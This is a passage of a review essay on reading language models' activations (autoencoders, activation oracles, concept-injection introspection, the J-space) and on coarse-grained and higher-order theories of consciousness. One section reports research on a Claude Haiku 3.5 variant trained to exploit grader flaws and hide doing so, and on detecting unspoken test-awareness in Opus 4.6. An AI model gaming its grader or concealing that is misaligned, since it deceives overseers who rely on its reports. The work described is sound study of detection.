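In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims by extending the method. Scores on all of their tests improved early in training, but some of the scores for detecting hidden problems fell when training continued. Someone building such a reader therefore can't use the reconstruction score alone to decide when to stop training.

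*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that this score also differs from the target's sensitivity to a change. The word "not" might account for only 1% of the variance in an activation but reverse the target's answer. If a description left it out, its FVE would fall by only 0.01.

When a description seems false, it can also be unclear whether it is about the text or the model's computation. Suppose a text is a baking recipe and the description says it is about dogs. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such a description implausible rather than false, because it could conceivably be true of the model's computation. The same ambiguity arises with the record that might be about an edge or about the activity the edge causes. Checking descriptions against the text measures their errors only if they are about the text.

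### Text and prior knowledge as rival sources

A description can be fluent and true without depending on anything the target model has inferred. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using the tasks about currencies and similar facts. They gave a model the original text but no activations and asked it the same questions. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the answering model only the reconstruction. The averages below are for Llama 3.1, and the last is calculated from their scores on the six tasks.

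| What the answering model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations, after LatentQA training | 0.64 |
| Activations, without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 |
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 0.64 |

The trained reader did no better than a model that never saw the target's activity. With another model, Ministral, it did worse, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.68 for the text alone. A reader could have succeeded by recovering "Japan" from the activations and answering "yen" from its own knowledge, so these tasks can show whether the target has lost information about its input, but not whether it has added any.

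*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and model. Li and colleagues, however, trained working readers with the method, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain their negative result.

They then gave the reader and the target different knowledge. When the reader had learned something the target had not, it often answered from its own knowledge. The reader only described knowledge that the target had added to the text when both models had similar knowledge.

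One way to rule out both the text and the reader as sources of an answer is to put a fact only in the target's weights. The secret-word test does this, because the word was not in the prompt and the oracle learned to read activations from the original model, before anyone trained the target to keep the secret. The 21% score is low, but it is better evidence that the oracle reads activations than 92% on a task where the input contains the answer.

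One of the most impressive tests of the natural language autoencoders was less well controlled. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, and automated investigators that used the autoencoder could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to those documents. But Fraser-Taliente and his co-authors had built the autoencoder from copies of the same altered model, so its weights already contained the information. There is some evidence that the activations mattered too, because descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the grading system's flaws as such, though those autoencoders presumably started with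 the same information. A stronger control would apply the same autoencoder to activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 and check whether its descriptions still mentioned the study.

There is no direct way to check claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and his co-authors searched the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. They found such signs in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. A reader could have produced this result by noticing that the text resembled a test, so the researchers also kept the prompts the same and added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested. The descriptions changed in the expected direction, so they depended at least partly on the activations.

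### Reading oneself and reading another model

Most of these readers begin as copies of the target because a different model can perform much worse. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations from one layer, it averaged 8% on the six tasks, while Llama averaged 61% when reading its own activations from the same layer.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested whether models have privileged access, meaning they can learn to explain their own computations better than other models can. It covered explanations of what an internal feature represents, what happens when researchers replace part of the activity, and what happens when they remove part of the input. In all three cases, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. When explaining features, a model also did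 better the more similar it was to the model being explained.

The link with similarity suggests that the advantage comes from a shared internal code. If so, a model doesn't need access to its own current state to have the advantage, because an identical copy on another computer would have it too.

Results for predicting behaviour are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on the same data about how one of them responds to changes in a prompt. The other model learned to predict those responses just as well, so there was no sign of privileged access. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. The outside models in that study saw only the target's inputs and outputs. The target's advantage may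 disappear when an outside model is trained on many examples of its behaviour.

### Asking a model about a change to its own activity

In all these methods, researchers take activations out of the target. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) describes experiments that leave them inside. A researcher adds a vector that represents a known concept to a model's activations, a technique called concept injection. The researcher tells the model that this may happen, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Some models could sometimes detect the thought and identify the concept.

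In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detect injected concepts about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of 100 trials, and the model reports 10 of the 50 injections with no false alarms. All 10 "yes" answers are correct, but only 50 of the 90 "no" answers are. On average, an answer removes about 0.11 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about whether a concept was injected.

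If a model says "volcano" after researchers inject a "volcano" vector, that is weak evidence that it detected the injection, because the vector makes it more likely to talk about volcanoes. Saying that there was an injection is better evidence, since nothing about volcanoes suggests tampering. But the injection could also make the model say "yes" to any question. A low rate of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because researchers measure false alarms without an injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) controls for this better by keeping the injection and asking questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) has the model answer "1" or "2", so that a general tendency to say "yes" would not count as detection.

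Several groups have repeated the basic result. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in its trained role as an assistant, and they infer that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in large open models and found that detecting an injection is partly separate from identifying the injected concept. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably name the concept, and their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the right concept.

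This suggests that the models have a coarse-grained record of their own activity. This record groups "volcano", "justice" and many other injected concepts together as "something is unusual" and loses the differences between them. It resembles Minsky's B-brain, which could recognise that the A-brain was confused without understanding what the A-brain was working on.

Lederman and Mahowald also investigated whether an injection makes the ordinary text of the prompt seem unexpected, with the model responding to this mismatch. If so, the record could be about the text rather than the activity. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to vary how unexpected the text is while keeping the size of the disturbance constant.

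### Activity that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), looks for the part of a model's activity that the model could report. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For example, suppose raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score of the word "volcano" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. Activity with a high average rate for a word can lead the model to produce that word, even if the model is about to say something else.

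The researchers call the representations they find this way the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that drew on discussions with Lindsey, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. The J-space is also a coarse-graining, because the lens does not distinguish between two patterns of activity if their differences do not affect the model's words.

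An ordinary decoder could find a concept that the model never uses. The lens makes this less likely because it selects activity by its effect on the output. But for the same reason, if changing these representations alters the output, that mostly confirms that the lens worked. Gurnee and colleagues also claim that the J-space supports deliberate reasoning and flexible use. We can test this by changing a representation that the model uses to reach an answer but does not include in its output. For instance, if a model has to name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing "France" with "Japan" in the J-space should change the answer from euros to yen.

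### Readers inside and outside the model

| Case | What reads the activity | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA and activation oracles | A separately trained copy | None, unless researchers use the answers to change it |
| Natural language autoencoders | A separately trained copy | None, unless researchers edit a description and insert the result |
| Detection of an injected concept | The model's own later processing | Changes its report |
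| J-space | The model's own later processing | Changes what it says |

An oracle is external to the target even when it starts as an exact copy, because the target would behave the same way if nobody ran the oracle. Its success shows that information can be decoded from the target's activity, but not that the target uses it. The experiments with edited descriptions go further by showing that later parts of the target respond to the activity the descriptions pick out. This supports the claim that the activity itself has content, but does not show that the target contains any record of that activity.

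Part of the model reads the J-space, but activity that is ready to produce the word "volcano" is presumably about volcanoes rather than the model's own activity. A system can be ready to say "volcano" without representing that it is representing one. The detection of injected concepts is the best candidate here for an internal record of internal activity. But the detector gives almost no false alarms, so its reading is nearly the same whenever nobody has interfered with the model, and these experiments don't show that the model uses it in ordinary operation.

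## Judging whether experience is a coarse level of brain activity

Someone who reaches for a cup is aware of seeing it and wanting it, but not of the individual neurons that control the movement. Experience is also fairly stable, while the activity of single neurons is noisy. Yet experience is far too detailed to match a variable with only two values, such as whether the overheating lamp is on. It therefore seems to correspond to brain activity at some scale in between. In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020) use the term "scale problem" for the question of which scale that is.

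Several theories identify experience with a coarse level of the brain's own activity and posit no separate reader of that level. On Dretske's view, by contrast, experience comes before the system discards detail. "Coarse" here refers to the amount of detail in a description, not to a stage of processing. Ray Jackendoff and Jesse Prinz place experience at an intermediate stage between the eye and abstract thought, but any stage can be described finely or coarsely.

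### Closed, but informed about the world

Chang and colleagues propose that a process is conscious if it predicts itself and also carries information about its environment. They build on work by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, who, according to *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014), adapted an idea from systems theory: a system is closed if one can describe it without mentioning its environment. If Y is the process and E is its environment, the information that flows in at each step is

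J = I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Yₜ),

which is what the environment adds to a prediction of Y's next state when its present state is known. A process can have zero flow simply because it has nothing to do with its environment. To exclude this case, the theory uses non-trivial information closure, or NTIC:

NTIC = I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ) − I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Yₜ).

Suppose a universe contains only a tide, which alternates between high and low at every step, and one device. The device is either a clock, which alternates by itself, or a gauge, which shows what the tide was one step earlier.

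| Device | I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ) | Flow | NTIC | Conscious on this theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock set to match the tide | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Clock set at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gauge that is always right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Gauge that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.32 bits | No |

The last gauge has positive NTIC but fails the theory's second requirement, that the process be closed against the full detail of the universe, including the detail it summarises. When a process meets this requirement, the flow is zero and NTIC equals I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ). The theory equates the degree of consciousness with NTIC and the content of consciousness with the current state of the process.

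A randomly set clock that happened to be right would be physically identical to the first clock. The theory still treats them differently, because mutual information depends on what else could have happened. Chang and colleagues want a later version of the theory to measure individual states, but such measures also depend on probabilities.

### Why a fine level fails

The main argument for a coarse level is that averaging removes noise. Suppose the clock consists of 101 neurons, each of which should switch to the opposite of the current majority at every step. Heat in the surroundings makes each neuron do the wrong thing 40% of the time, independently of the others. A single neuron's present state is almost useless for predicting its next one, whereas full knowledge of the surroundings would determine it, so the leak is nearly one bit. The majority switches correctly about 98% of the time,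 and its leak is only 0.14 bits. With 1,001 neurons, the majority would fail less than once in a billion steps, and the leak would be negligible. Chang and colleagues point out that brains seem to use such averages, for example when a neuron's firing rate matters more than the exact timing of each impulse.

Coarse-graining can bring a level of brain activity closer to being closed, but it can never add information about the environment. If two levels are both closed and one is a simplification of the other, the theory therefore assigns the finer level at least as high a degree of consciousness. It assigns a coarse level a higher degree only when the finer levels are not closed.

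Chang and colleagues also argue that NTIC must peak at an intermediate scale. NTIC requires both a process and an environment for it to carry information about, so there can be none if either takes up the entire universe. In a universe of 10 bits, a system of 5 bits could share up to 5 bits with its environment, but a system of 8 bits could share only 2. However, a brain is a tiny part of the universe, so this argument would favour larger systems, such as cities, over brains. It also doesn't explain why human experience should match populations of neurons.

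Exact closure is also hard to reconcile with surprise. When a fire alarm interrupts someone who is reading, the approaching sound waves contain information about the person's next experience that the present experience does not. The information flow into the process is then above zero, so the process is not conscious by the strict definition. In discussing theories that treat perception as prediction, Chang and colleagues suggest that a process could admit the minimum information needed to correct its errors. That is sensible, but it replaces exact closure with approximate closure, so the theory would need a limit on how much information a conscious process can admit.

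### Predictions and evidence

According to the theory, a circuit that mostly responds to its latest input is unconscious. Chang and colleagues use this to explain reflexes, blindsight and well-practised skills, and predict that closure should fall as practice makes a task automatic. They expect planning and imagination to be conscious, because these can continue without new input. Nobody measured closure in the relevant circuits to support these explanations, so they show only that the theory can fit familiar facts.

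A sharper prediction concerns cutting a densely connected network in half. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's causal structure is irreducible to its parts, predicts that both halves would be conscious. Chang and colleagues suspect the cut might destroy closure and leave neither half conscious, though they call this prediction premature.

They cite two experiments on salamander retinas, neither of which was designed to test the theory. Groups of retinal cells carried information about upcoming stimuli and about their own future activity. This shows that neural populations can have something like the required property. But few people think a retina is conscious by itself, so the result is at least as much a problem for the theory as evidence for it.

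Chang and colleagues don't claim to explain what it is like to be in a given state. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* lists their theory among those that link consciousness to information, and argues that most of them do not specify how information comes to be felt, or why it is felt only from a first-person perspective.

### Stable divisions of neural activity

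An older approach is to start with mental states and look for the divisions of neural activity that fit them. In *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2007) treat the activity of all the neurons as a point in a large space. A psychologist's distinction between wakefulness and sleep divides this space into two regions, because each point belongs with one state or the other. As the activity changes, the point moves between the regions and produces a sequence of labels.

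On this view, the neural facts are necessary for the psychological description but not sufficient, because one could divide the space of neural states in countless other ways. The psychologist's categories supply the missing context, and they are good categories only if the division they produce is stable under the brain's dynamics.

Two kinds of division pass. The first follows a regular cycle, as wakefulness and sleep do. The second is a generating partition, for which the complete sequence of labels identifies the exact underlying state. For example, suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. If we record only whether each number is in the lower or upper half, the sequence begins lower, upper, lower, lower, upper. The first label only shows which half the starting number is in, but the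 endless sequence fits only one starting number. Grouping the first quarter of the range with the third, and the second with the fourth, does not give a generating partition. Under that grouping, 0.1 and 0.6 get the same label and both lead to 0.2, so their labels never differ.

A generating partition can fail the test that Chang and colleagues use. If the starting number is random, the labels "lower" and "upper" behave like tosses of a fair coin. The current label doesn't help predict the next label, but the exact number determines the next label, so the leak is a full bit. The two approaches can therefore give different answers about which level of the same brain is the right one.

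Atmanspacher and beim Graben accept that some plausible psychological categories may turn out to be unstable, and say this would be a strong reason to doubt those categories. They also suggest that psychology may be fragmented because its models rest on divisions with no well-defined translation between them. Both possibilities are hard to check because researchers know generating partitions for very few systems.

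In *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008) searched electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp for metastable states. A system stays in such a state for a long time before switching to another. Their method splits the data in half, then splits each piece in half again, so ten rounds give 1,024 cells with nearly equal numbers of data points. It counts how often the activity moves from each cell to each other cell, then identifies the metastable states as groups of cells that the activity seldom leaves. Because switches between groups are rare, knowing what came before the current group adds little to a prediction of the next one.

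In one subject's recording, the groups closely matched the subject's mental states, although the method used only the EEG. This is the most direct evidence for any of these theories because it compares macrostates with mental states and not just with stimuli. But it comes from one recording, and the method searched for states that last, so it suits broad conditions, such as being awake or asleep, better than the fleeting contents of experience.

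### Experience as a path through macrostates

Dynamical emergence theory makes a bolder claim with similar mathematics. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, identify experience with a system's path through its coarse-grained macrostates. These must come from a generating partition or from a Markov partition, whose labels form a Markov chain. The theory has three requirements:

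- Inherence: experience does not depend on an outside interpreter, so neither can the properties of the system that give rise to it.
- Structure: the macrostates and the transitions between them must have the same structure as experience, including the differences that the person can discern.
- Effectiveness: the macrostates must make a difference to what happens next.

Moyal and colleagues regard the first two as jointly sufficient for some degree of experience, and the third as a consequence of how they define structure. They argue that the macrostates must be discrete because people cannot notice differences between two colours or two sounds below a certain size. Physically different systems can have the same experience if their macrostates are organised in the same way.

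The proposal includes three measurements. Representational capacity depends on all the paths the system could take, and should fall from full alertness to coma. It is zero if every path is possible, because then nothing separates one region of the space from another. The amount of experience depends on the complexity of the path the system actually takes, so an alert person should have more of it when looking at a crowded scene than at a blank field. The nature of experience depends on which macrostates the path passes through, how long it stays in each, and how similar they are. Seeing a red dot for 500 milliseconds would involve the same macrostate as seeing it for 600, but for less time.

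The theory predicts that macrostates will match experience better than the activity of individual neurons, and that similar macrostates will correspond to experiences that people rate as similar. Moyal and colleagues suggest testing this with EEG and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), but they report no new data. They also plan to choose their measure of similarity by how well it fits people's ratings. Agreement with those same ratings would be weak evidence for the theory, so a fair test would fix the measure first and then use it to predict ratings of new stimuli.

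The requirement of inherence is difficult to meet. The theory takes its macrostates partly from Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?*, which argues that macrostates depend on both the system's dynamics and what an observer can measure. In *Dynamical emergence of phenomenal consciousness*, Moyal and Edelman accept that a scientist must start by choosing what to measure, but they regard that choice as part of the search, not part of the result. They predict that the most predictive macrostates will be similar whether the data come from EEG, fMRI or electrodes in the brain. If different instruments kept producing different macrostates, it would be hard to maintain that the brain alone determines them.

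### Several levels may qualify

The four-state system had two closed pairings, neither of which was a simplification of the other, and a brain could have far more closed levels. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) mentions one response to there being many levels, which is to deny that any level of causation is privileged. That may be acceptable for causation, but there seems to be a fact about how detailed a person's experience is, such as whether crimson and scarlet look different to them.

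Integrated information theory allows only one level of a system to be conscious. Chang and colleagues reject this restriction and accept that several consciousnesses could exist at different scales of one brain. Their theory has more trouble with two independent closed processes, each carrying information about its own environment, because together they form a third process that also meets its definition of consciousness. Chang and colleagues admit that the theory can't determine whether there are one, two or three consciousnesses in this case. They call this a significant weakness and hope that a measure of integration will solve it.

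Moyal and colleagues also hold that many levels can be valid at once, and point out that experience has levels too, since crimson is a kind of red and red is a kind of colour. This works if the levels are all parts of one experience, but their requirements give no way to tell whether two levels belong to one experience or two. Atmanspacher and beim Graben face a smaller difficulty, because "awake" and "seeing red" are two descriptions of one person, and the psychologist's question determines which is relevant.

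A search for the right level can also succeed too easily. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) notes that if a set of macrostates doesn't follow its own laws, one can redefine the macrostates until it does, which secures the result "by *fiat*". A level found by such a search therefore needs independent support, such as the match with mental states that Allefeld and his co-authors found. Theories still disagree about which grain of description matters, which is partly why the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8 when Chandaria and colleagues worked through illustrative assessments of current language models.

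### Systems that nobody thinks are conscious

Under Chang and colleagues' definition, the tide gauge that never errs is conscious to the degree of one bit. They accept that some passive systems could be conscious, including networks in which signals travel only forwards. They reply that real sensors are usually too noisy and detect too little of the environment for a copying device to achieve closure. This makes such cases rare, but a good enough gauge would still qualify, and the reply doesn't apply to a clock set to match the tide, because the clock doesn't need a sensor.

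Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, describe three ways a measure of consciousness can apply too widely. It may also count as conscious the parts of a conscious system, the system combined with irrelevant objects, or a group of conscious people. Chang and colleagues partly address the problem of irrelevant objects, since on their account adding an isolated process to a conscious one doesn't raise the degree of consciousness. But their difficulty with independent processes also applies to groups. Fekete and his co-authors argue that a good measure should depend on properties a whole system actually has, regardless of where an observer draws its boundary.

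Moyal and Edelman argue that a gas in a container has no experience because the joint motion of its molecules has no meaningful structure. But the number of molecules in one chamber of the Ehrenfest gas forms a Markov chain, which is a kind of structure. To exclude this gas, they would need to say how much structure experience requires.

Dynamical emergence theory also implies that ordinary digital computers can't be conscious. In a 2012 chapter, Fekete and Edelman concluded that a machine could be conscious only if it were an analogue system that changes continuously and interacts with its surroundings. Moyal and colleagues adopt the argument that a computer's states represent things only because people have agreed on what the voltages stand for. This resembles Lerchner's objection, and Ma and Kanai's reply applies here too. By the theory's own standard, the way a transistor physically groups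 voltages should count, regardless of what people take those voltages to stand for.

Atmanspacher and beim Graben apply their method to systems that already have mental states, so they don't have to determine which systems have them. Their stability conditions come from the physics of heat, and gases in equilibrium satisfy the original versions. Stability is therefore not enough to distinguish a system with a mind from a gas, and they don't propose another test.

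### A level that is about nothing

Suppose someone moves the tide clock to a coast where the tide is high whenever it is low at home. The clock is now always wrong but, like the reversed lamp, it carries as much information as before. In the theory of Chang and colleagues, its degree of consciousness and its content are unchanged. They define content as the current state of the process, which determines *which* experience the system has, and this definition gives no sense in which that state could misrepresent the tide. Requiring information about the environment rules out levels that have no connection with the world, but it doesn't provide a standard of correctness.

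Moyal and colleagues say that basic awareness consists of representations of aspects of the world, such as the body. They expect the similarities among macrostates to mirror the similarities among stimuli. As with Lässig's networks, such relations could help determine which macrostate goes with red, but not whether that macrostate is about a red object or about earlier activity in the visual system. Moyal and colleagues offer no account of error that would decide between these two possibilities.

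Atmanspacher and beim Graben conclude that meaning needs more than a stable partition. States with similar contents should lie near one another in neural space, and the meaning of a complex symbol should depend on its parts. The symbol's user also needs a body and goals. They describe a toy world in which only orange things are edible. An agent there needs just two categories, "orange" and "not orange", because its survival depends only on that distinction. This view is close to the theories of Millikan and Shea, in which content depends on use. It also implies that the agent's categories get their content from what it does with them, not from the stability of its neural activity.

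Dreams again raise the question of what a conscious process represents. Chang and colleagues have no settled explanation of dreams, but they count the rest of the brain as part of a conscious process's environment, and they speculate that a dreaming brain may sustain a process that is informationally closed with respect to that inner environment. If so, when someone dreams of a tiger, the conscious level carries information about activity elsewhere in the brain, not about an actual tiger.

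## Judging whether experience is one brain system's summary of another

A brain could have stable, self-predicting levels of activity without any part of it registering whether the person is seeing something. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, this registering turns visual activity into experience. These theories therefore depend on the record claim, but they differ on how much detail the record contains.

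### Something or nothing

People in vision experiments often have to say both whether they saw anything and what it was. "Yes, I saw something" is the right answer whether they saw a circle, a square or a word. Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, proposes that the brain uses a separate "awareness state" to give this answer. The state varies only between absent and present, and doesn't record what is there.

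The model has three layers. The sensory input X consists of the strengths of various features. The perceptual state W is the brain's estimate of what produced the input, which could be any of many things or nothing at all. The awareness state A groups all of those things together as "present". To estimate A from an input x, the brain would use Bayes' rule:

P(A | x) ∝ P(A) Σ_W P(W | A) P(x | W).

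The sum for "present" adds up how well each possible thing explains the input, weighted by how common that thing is, so the total doesn't show which thing was present.

One of Fleming's simulations uses two striped patterns, one tilted left and one tilted right. A left tilt gives the "left" feature an average strength of 1.5 and the "right" feature an average of 0.5, and a right tilt does the reverse. When there is no pattern, both average 0.5. Each feature also has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The percentages below follow from these values if a pattern appears half the time and the two tilts are equally common.

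| Strength of "left" and "right" features | Chance that a pattern is there | Chance of a left tilt, if one is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 53% | 73% |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 41% | 73% |

Both inputs are equally good evidence about the tilt. But someone who reports whichever answer is more likely would claim to have seen a pattern only when the strengths are 1.5 and 0.5. With the weaker input, the person would deny seeing anything but could still guess the tilt better than chance, much as people with blindsight do. An earlier model could reproduce this too, but it treated "nothing" as one more category alongside "left" and "right", whereas Fleming puts the choice between something and nothing on a higher level.

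This arrangement is lopsided, because many perceptual states count as "present" and only one counts as "absent". Suppose something appears half the time and is equally likely to be any of 100 shapes. When the brain becomes certain that nothing is there, the probability of "nothing" rises from 1/2 to 1, a change of 1 bit. When it becomes certain that a circle is there, the probability of "circle" rises from 1/200 to 1, a change of about 7.6 bits. In the awareness state, becoming certain of either "present" or "absent" is a change of 1 bit.

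If larger changes of this kind cause more neural activity, as some theories of perception hold, activity across the perceptual system should be higher when people see something than when they see nothing. Brain imaging does show a widespread surge, known as global ignition, when people report seeing a word that another image has almost hidden. Fleming simulated such experiments and found that the difference between "seen" and "unseen" trials grew as the input became more precise.

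However, ignition is weak evidence for the separate awareness state, because a model with no upper level would predict the same 1 bit and 7.6 bits if it gave "nothing" a probability of 1/2 and each shape 1/200. The more distinctive prediction is that presence and absence should produce equally strong responses somewhere in the brain.

Some evidence supports this. Merten and Nieder trained monkeys to report whether a faint shape had appeared, and told them which movement to make only with a later cue, to separate the judgement from preparing a movement. Some prefrontal neurons responded when the monkeys judged a shape present and others when they judged it absent, with similar strength and timing. In a brain-imaging study of people, Christensen and colleagues found that a region at the very front of the brain responded equally to clear presence and clear absence, although a wider network responded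 more to presence. Fleming contrasts this with global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems. On that theory, the prefrontal cortex should show little activity when there is nothing to broadcast.

But the researchers had trained the monkeys to report absence, so the neurons may have encoded an answer rather than an awareness of seeing nothing. Fleming also predicts that disabling the awareness state should abolish reports of seeing but leave performance intact. He adds that a failure to find this would not be surprising, since several prefrontal areas may be able to do the same job. This makes the prediction hard to refute. He presents the model mainly as an account of reports, but he also considers a stronger reading in which experience depends on the same mechanism. On that reading, the awareness state might be necessary for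 experience but not sufficient.

One of his thought experiments helps to settle what the awareness state would be about. Someone sitting in a dark room is told that there may have been a faint flash. Suppose activity in the early visual areas is the same whether the person's eyes were open or closed. A person whose eyes were closed can still be sure of having seen nothing, so the awareness state must also use information about whether the eyes were open. If there was a flash, "absent" correctly describes what this person saw but not what happened in the room. A state that follows this pattern is about seeing, not about the room.

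### Crimson and scarlet

Crimson and scarlet look different, but the awareness state is the same for both. Any theory that derives the content of experience from a summary faces this problem, because a summary can't explain differences it leaves out. To determine everything about an experience, a summary would have to differ between any two visual states that the person experiences differently. It could still leave out a great deal about individual neurons, but for someone who can tell 1,000 shades apart, it would need about 10 bits to identify the shade in view.

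Fleming answers that the visual state supplies the detail. He calls this a variant of joint determination, a view he attributes to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and the philosopher Richard Brown, on which both levels contribute to what an experience is like. This solves the problem, but it leaves the summary contributing only the fact that something is there, so most of the content of the experience doesn't come from the summary.

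Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, compare this answer with its rivals by asking how each handles similarity. People experience red as more like orange than like green. Researchers can ask people to rate the similarity of every pair of colours, then compare these ratings with the similarity of the brain activity that the colours produce. Researchers can decode colours from two areas of the visual cortex, V1 and V4, but the similarities between patterns of activity match those that people report only in V4. This suggests that V4, and not V1, is part of the basis of colour experience.

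| Option | What the second system holds | What determines the shade |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (Fleming's model) | Whether the visual state is strong or reliable enough | The visual state |
| Pointer | Where to find the visual state | The visual state |
| Index with its own similarities (Lau's later theory) | An index for each visual state | Similarities among the indices |
| Full re-representation (David Rosenthal, Stanislas Dehaene) | The content itself | The second system's version of it |

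Rosenthal's version requires a thought about the visual state, while in Dehaene's version both representations are about the world. In both versions, the second system must reproduce whatever similarities the person experiences.

How demanding this is depends on which similarities are involved. On a modest view, people experience only the relations between things they are currently seeing, such as a red cup beside an orange one. All the options can accommodate this. On a bolder view, the whole range of possible colour experiences affects what each one is like. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows the user's position relative to everything else on the screen. Lau infers that a creature whose only possible visual experience was a flash of light would not experience the flash as having any particular colour.

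The bolder view fits a gate or a pointer, because the visual system already has the whole structure. It is harder to reconcile with full re-representation, because the second system would have to reproduce the whole structure for every experience. To test the view, an experimenter would have to change the range of possible patterns in the visual system, then recreate an earlier pattern exactly and check whether the experience differed. Fleming and Shea cite a partial test by Song and colleagues, who used training to strengthen the connections between two points in people's visual space. This also changed how far apart other, untrained points appeared. But the training may have altered the activity at the untrained points, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the overall structure.

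The term "pointer" comes from computing, where one memory location can hold the address of another. Block, in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, explains that a prefrontal pointer would monitor a visual state and let other systems retrieve its content without containing that content itself. This saves bits only if different shades share the same address. If each shade had its own address, the pointer would need about 10 bits to cover 1,000 shades, and a scientist could work out the shade from the pointer alone. Lau's indices are closer to having separate addresses, since they differ in ways that reflect the similarities among visual states.

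Block also suggests a mixture, in which the prefrontal cortex represents general features such as "red" and "rectangle" and uses pointers for the exact shade and shape. On this view, a coarse summary has some content of its own but need not account for every visible difference.

### What prefrontal activity can show

If the prefrontal cortex contains a full version of each experience, researchers should be able to decode the experience's details from prefrontal activity. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image and the viewer's experience alternates between them. Researchers have decoded which image monkeys are experiencing from prefrontal activity, using eye movements instead of reports. However, in a large collaboration between supporters of rival theories, researchers could distinguish faces from letters in human prefrontal activity, but not which way a face was turned. Three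 laboratories found that prefrontal and parietal activity lasted only a few hundred milliseconds, even when people looked at an image for up to a second and a half.

That last result is hard to reconcile with full re-representation, unless people are conscious of an image only briefly while believing that they see it continuously. Block says some researchers take this possibility seriously. They would then have to reject the reports they otherwise rely on to identify conscious states.

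Block argues that decoding settles much less than either side supposes. Failing to decode a face's orientation doesn't count against a theory that uses pointers, because pointers don't represent orientation. Successful decoding may reveal what the subject was thinking about rather than what the subject was experiencing. Block calls this the bored monkey problem, because a monkey with nothing to do except watch moving stripes might well notice which way the stripes are going.

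His best evidence comes from an experiment by Sergent and colleagues, who played people vowels in varying amounts of noise. In some sessions the listeners had to identify the vowels, and in others they did other tasks, such as looking for a green circle. At the threshold of hearing, a vowel either produced widespread brain activity or did not, with few cases in between. When listeners had to report the vowels, this activity accurately predicted whether they heard them.

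In the other sessions, the researchers sometimes asked listeners what was on their minds. Only 19% of the answers were "the sound", rising to 33% for the clearest vowels. Listeners tended to give this answer when the widespread activity had occurred, so Block points out that the activity could reflect thinking about the sound. He adds that some vowels were clear enough for people to identify about 95% of the time when asked to, yet most answers about such vowels in the other sessions were not "the sound". People may have heard them in the background without thinking about them, as someone at a lecture may hear a noisy lorry outside.

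This shows that the activity is not a pure measure of experience, but not that people had experiences without the activity. A vowel that is easy to identify when listening for it might go unheard by someone doing arithmetic. The experiment never measured experience separately from both attention and thought.

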